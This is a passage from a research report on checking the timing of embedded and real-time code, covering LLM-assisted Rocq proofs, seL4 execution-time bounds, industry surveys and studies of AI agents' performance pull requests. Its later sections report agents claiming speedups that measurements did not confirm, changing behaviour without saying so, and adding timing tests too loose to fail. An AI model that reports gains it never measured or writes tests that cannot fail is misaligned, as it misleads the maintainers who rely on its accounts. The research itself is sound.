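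PROSA, a library of scheduling theory for Rocq, lets researchers check such results by machine, but the work is slow. CertiCAN, which certifies timing results for the CAN networks common in cars, took 18,852 lines of Rocq on top of the PROSA proofs it reused. Another team needed 4,135 lines just to connect PROSA's results to a verified operating-system kernel. Even a simple change to the theory can require dozens of hours repairing existing proofs.

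PROVE-RT uses language models to do some of this work. It breaks a published analysis into definitions, assumptions and lemmas, and orders them so that each comes after those it depends on. It then looks up the relevant parts of PROSA's documentation, has the model write the formal statements with the proofs left blank, and has it fill in the proofs. This succeeded for 44.7% of the evaluation set. Asking leading models directly did not work reliably, partly because PROSA is almost the only public source of such proofs for models to learn from.

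A failed proof attempt does little harm if the checker rejects it. The greater risk is that Rocq accepts a file that does not prove the intended result. Rocq can compile a file in which some statements are marked "Admitted", which means they are accepted without proof, so users have to search for these marks. They also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

Even if the scheduling formula is proved correct, its results depend on the execution times that engineers put into it. In the earlier example of three tasks sharing a processor, task 3 can finish late if engineers underestimate the WCET of task 2.

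### From loop bounds to microseconds

Work on the seL4 kernel shows how far proofs about execution time have progressed. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and Tolmach and Klaus explain that a machine-checked proof shows this code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof does not cover how long the kernel takes to run. Sewell, Kam and Heiser, whose work on loop bounds was discussed earlier, addressed part of that gap.

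Sewell had already helped build a tool that shows that seL4's machine code matches its C source. Sewell, Kam and Heiser used it to show that certain paths through the kernel can never run, and to automatically find bounds for all of the kernel's loops that hold for the machine code. This removes the danger that an annotation is wrong, or that the compiler rearranges a loop after someone has annotated it.

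A separate WCET analyzer then calculated the worst-case execution time from the proved loop bounds and a model of the processor's caches and pipeline. Nobody had proved that this model matches the real chip, so an error in it could make the calculated bound too low.

The function `highest` shows why the hardware model matters. Its contract limits the loop to 499 passes. Suppose each pass takes six instructions, one of which loads a reading from memory. On the ESP32-C6, the RISC-V chip that Hölscher and colleagues analysed, a load from the main on-chip memory takes 3 cycles. If the other five instructions take 1 cycle each, the loop takes 499 × 8 = 3,992 cycles, or about 25 microseconds at 160 MHz.

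Suppose instead that the function searches a table in flash memory, which the chip reads through its cache. If the analyzer cannot show that any of the loads will hit the cache, it has to allow 347 cycles for each. The bound rises to 499 × 352 = 175,648 cycles, or about 1.1 milliseconds, which is 44 times the first bound, although the code and the theorem are the same. A check against a 100-microsecond deadline would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

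The formal model of RISC-V in Anthropic's project describes what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. RISC-V does not specify how many cycles an instruction takes, because manufacturers can build their chips differently. A theorem about execution time therefore also needs a timing model of a particular chip.

A useful intermediate step would be to prove that a program exits normally within a stated number of instructions. Anthropic and Theorem's method seems suited to this because it already works on machine code and proves that programs exit. Claude would have to find a numerical bound for every loop, which is harder than showing that the loop ends, but the checker would reject any bound that was too low. A WCET analyzer could then use the proved bounds in place of annotations from an engineer or a model.

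Proving the hardware model correct would be harder, because it would require a formal description of the chip's circuits, including its caches and pipeline, and a proof that the timing model never underestimates how long they take. Researchers could attempt this for a simple processor with a published design, but not for the many commercial chips whose designs are secret.

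## Surveys and repository studies of how AI-written code is checked in practice

Before AI assistants, most real-time engineers checked timing by measurement rather than with computed bounds or proofs. Surveys can show which methods engineers say they use, and public repositories can show which AI-written changes come with measurements and which ones maintainers accept. Neither can show whether the code in finished products meets its deadlines.

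### Timing practice before AI assistants

The most detailed figures come from *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems* (Akesson, Nasri and colleagues, 2021). Between December 2019 and April 2020, 120 people who worked on real-time systems in industry started the questionnaire, and 97 finished it. Each answered about one system they knew, and 75% of these systems had safety-critical parts.

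One question asked which methods they used to estimate worst-case execution time (WCET). Measurement tools were twice as common as static analysis tools, at 67.4% and 33.7%, and these figures include the 23.5% who used both. The answers therefore divide as follows:

| Tools used to estimate the WCET | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Measurement only | 43.9% |
| Measurement and static analysis | 23.5% |
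| Static analysis only | 10.2% |
| Neither | 22.4% |

The most common way respondents made sure that functions met their deadlines was to run tests and check for overruns (61%). Fewer than 10% used a commercial schedulability analysis tool, although more than 30% had their own. Among respondents with safety-critical systems, 7% took no specific action.

Testing may be enough for some of these systems. Only 15% of respondents said their most time-critical functions could never miss a deadline, while 45% said some misses were acceptable. Another 35% did not know, perhaps because some were managers or researchers.

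Akesson and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and those of other academics, and more than 80% of the respondents read research papers or dealt with researchers in other ways. Static analysis may therefore be even less common elsewhere in the industry. A team that checks AI-written code only by timing test runs follows a common older practice and runs the same risk of missing a rare slow path.

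### Surveys of AI use in embedded development

The largest recent survey of embedded developers comes from Black Duck (2025), which sells application security products. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 785 development and security professionals in June 2025, and 89% said their organizations used AI coding assistants. According to Black Duck, 25% of the organizations prohibited these assistants, but 75% of those (about 19% of the whole sample) admitted that developers used them anyway. Developers who break such a ban are unlikely to label the code as AI-written, so an investigator could not later connect a failure to it.

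RunSafe Security's survey of AI use in embedded development had a smaller sample, of more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany (Landon, 2025, *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices*). About half described their use of AI as moderate and more than a quarter as extensive, according to Help Net Security.

Several of the survey questions are about runtime protection, which RunSafe sells. Design Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software* reports that 60% of respondents already use runtime protection against memory errors and 91% plan to spend more on embedded security. These answers may be accurate, but they provide little information about timing. Runtime protection can stop an attacker from exploiting a memory error, but it does not show that a task meets its deadline,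 and it can add to the task's execution time.

A sponsor can also influence how people read survey results through its choice of headline. Black Duck emphasized that more than one in five organizations lack confidence in preventing security vulnerabilities caused by AI, although nearly four in five did not report this.

Estimates of daily AI use also depend on how the question is worded and which developers are counted. Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, says in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 72% of developers who have tried AI coding tools use them every day. But Sonar asked how often "you / your team or company" use them, so a developer who rarely uses AI could answer for a team that uses it daily. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found daily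 use among 51% of all professional developers, including those who had never tried the tools. The two results would agree if about 71% of developers had tried them.

Stack Overflow also found that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. This makes the vendors' high figures for embedded development plausible, although the 84% covers all kinds of software and includes people who had not yet started using them.

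Independent researchers have asked more about checking, but mostly outside embedded development. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, of how 163 software professionals in Finland validate AI-written code and which practices help them manage risks to its quality. For embedded software, Sun and Staron used focus groups and structured brainstorming with their ten experts. These methods can reveal practices that a questionnaire would miss, but a sample of ten is too small to show how common those practices are.

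A new survey could ask the two timing questions from Akesson and colleagues separately for AI-written and human-written code. The answers would show whether engineers check AI-written code differently.

### AI-written files in public repositories

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 19,816 files on GitHub. They searched for comments in which developers credited an AI tool, then used rules and a language model to remove false matches. For comparison, they chose human-written files from the same repositories, in the same language and of similar size where possible.

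The AI-written functions averaged 0.39 loops each, compared with 0.29, and nested them slightly more deeply. More loops could mean more work for a WCET analyst, but Mao and colleagues did not examine whether the loops had bounds, and they did not measure execution time or memory use.

They also conclude that AI-written code is less likely to use recursion, because it had 0.48 recursive functions per file and human-written code had 0.53. But the AI-written files contained far fewer functions, and about 7 in 100 of those were recursive, compared with 4 or 5 in 100 in the human-written files. Counting class methods too narrows this gap but does not reverse it. Since one recursive function can be enough to prevent a WCET bound, the share of programs with any recursion would be a more useful figure.

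In C, the language closest to embedded practice, the checker CodeQL raised 0.90 high-risk security alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 0.42 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. The difference is a reason to look more closely but weak evidence of real faults, because Tang and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged fixed programs about as often as vulnerable ones. Most of the files were in Python or JavaScript, and the sample includes only code whose developers had acknowledged using AI.

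### Changes that agents propose to speed up software

Coding agents now submit pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, all submitted between December 2024 and June 2026.

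| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Gave some evidence of better performance | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relied mainly on a benchmark, among those with evidence | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Relied mainly on reasoning about the code, among those with evidence | 51.4% | 39.3% |

The reasoning in the last row is usually a written argument, for example that the new code repeats less work, rather than a bound from a static analyzer. Only about 42% of the agents' pull requests and 43% of the human ones included a performance figure in their evidence.

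Among agents' pull requests that included evidence, the share relying mainly on a benchmark rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, slightly above the human rate. Peng and colleagues did not rerun any of the benchmarks, and they warn that agents may have learned to write plausible reports without measuring more carefully.

Pull requests rarely report how much memory or energy a change uses. A cache saves time by storing results, which takes memory. Of 96 caching or buffering changes that reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported using more memory. On a device with a fixed amount of memory, any unreported increase could mean the program no longer fits. Only 8 of the 1,699 pull requests that Peng and colleagues searched for figures reported energy use or monetary cost. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?* (Mitul and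 Opu, 2025) studied 216 agent pull requests that explicitly mentioned energy. Maintainers accepted the optimizations less often than the other changes, largely because the optimizations made the code harder to maintain.

### Merged changes that did not make the code faster

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, went further and ran some of the code. They identified 1,262 performance fixes that six AI agents had submitted up to October 2025. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and these were no more likely to be merged than the others.

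Projects that had never received a pull request from the agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while projects that had already merged at least 20 accepted 70%. Only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes included a request for a measurement.

Qi and colleagues then rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the code before and after each change, using three sizes of input. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered the claimed improvement, 3 helped less than claimed, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The researchers chose fixes they could build and time easily, so these proportions may not hold for agents' fixes in general.

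One fix outside this sample shows how easily a useless optimization can be merged. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changed an audio program to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks whether it has already processed the current recording but never saves the value needed for this check, so for decoded audio the program recomputes the frequencies every time. The picture on the screen is still correct, and the project's owner merged the fix after four minutes.

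Timing tests can be just as uninformative. GitHub Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. A useful regression test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, but many do not. Qi and colleagues were able to run the tests from 28 merged fixes on the old code, and for 17 of those fixes the tests passed.

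Acceptance rate is also a poor measure of quality when comparing agents with people. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined, 41% of agents' pull requests of all kinds were merged, compared with 80% of human ones. But many human authors could merge their own changes without anyone's approval. When only merges by someone other than the author were counted, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

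Agents seem to have more trouble getting performance work accepted than other work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports acceptance rates from 55.4% for performance changes to 84.0% for routine chores. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that maintainers accepted low-level optimizations more often than changes to user interfaces. Qi and colleagues, however, found little relation between how a fix removed an inefficiency and whether it was accepted.

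### Two policies for checking AI-written code

F´ (F Prime) is an open-source framework for flight software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its *F´ Generative AI Usage Guidelines* allow contributors to use AI but require them to disclose it. Each pull request has a field for whether the contributor used AI, and a section for which tool they used, which files it affected and how much they changed its output. Contributors are accountable for everything they submit, and must review and test the code, follow the project's coding standards and be ready to explain the design.

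This creates a record of authorship if contributors answer honestly. The guidelines do not mention execution time, stack use or memory limits. A contributor could follow every step and still submit a function without a bound on its worst-case execution time, unless the project's other rules or a reviewer prevented it. The guidelines cover contributions to the shared framework, so a space mission that uses F´ may apply stricter checks to its own software.

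Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO that includes a separate checking tool called "verify". They evaluated their own product, so their account is closer to a vendor's description than to an independent evaluation. In a pilot on active projects, developers used "verify" more than any other tool and also ran it on code they had written themselves. The developers did not fully trust the AI's output, even though it had scored well.

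The evaluation covered coding patterns and how developers used the assistant, not whether the code met its deadlines. But a company could offer a WCET analyzer in the same way, as a tool that developers or agents run before each commit. Speed would matter, because the developers in the pilot preferred the faster version of the assistant. A precise analysis can take hours for a single task, so a team could run a quick, cautious one after every edit and the precise one overnight.
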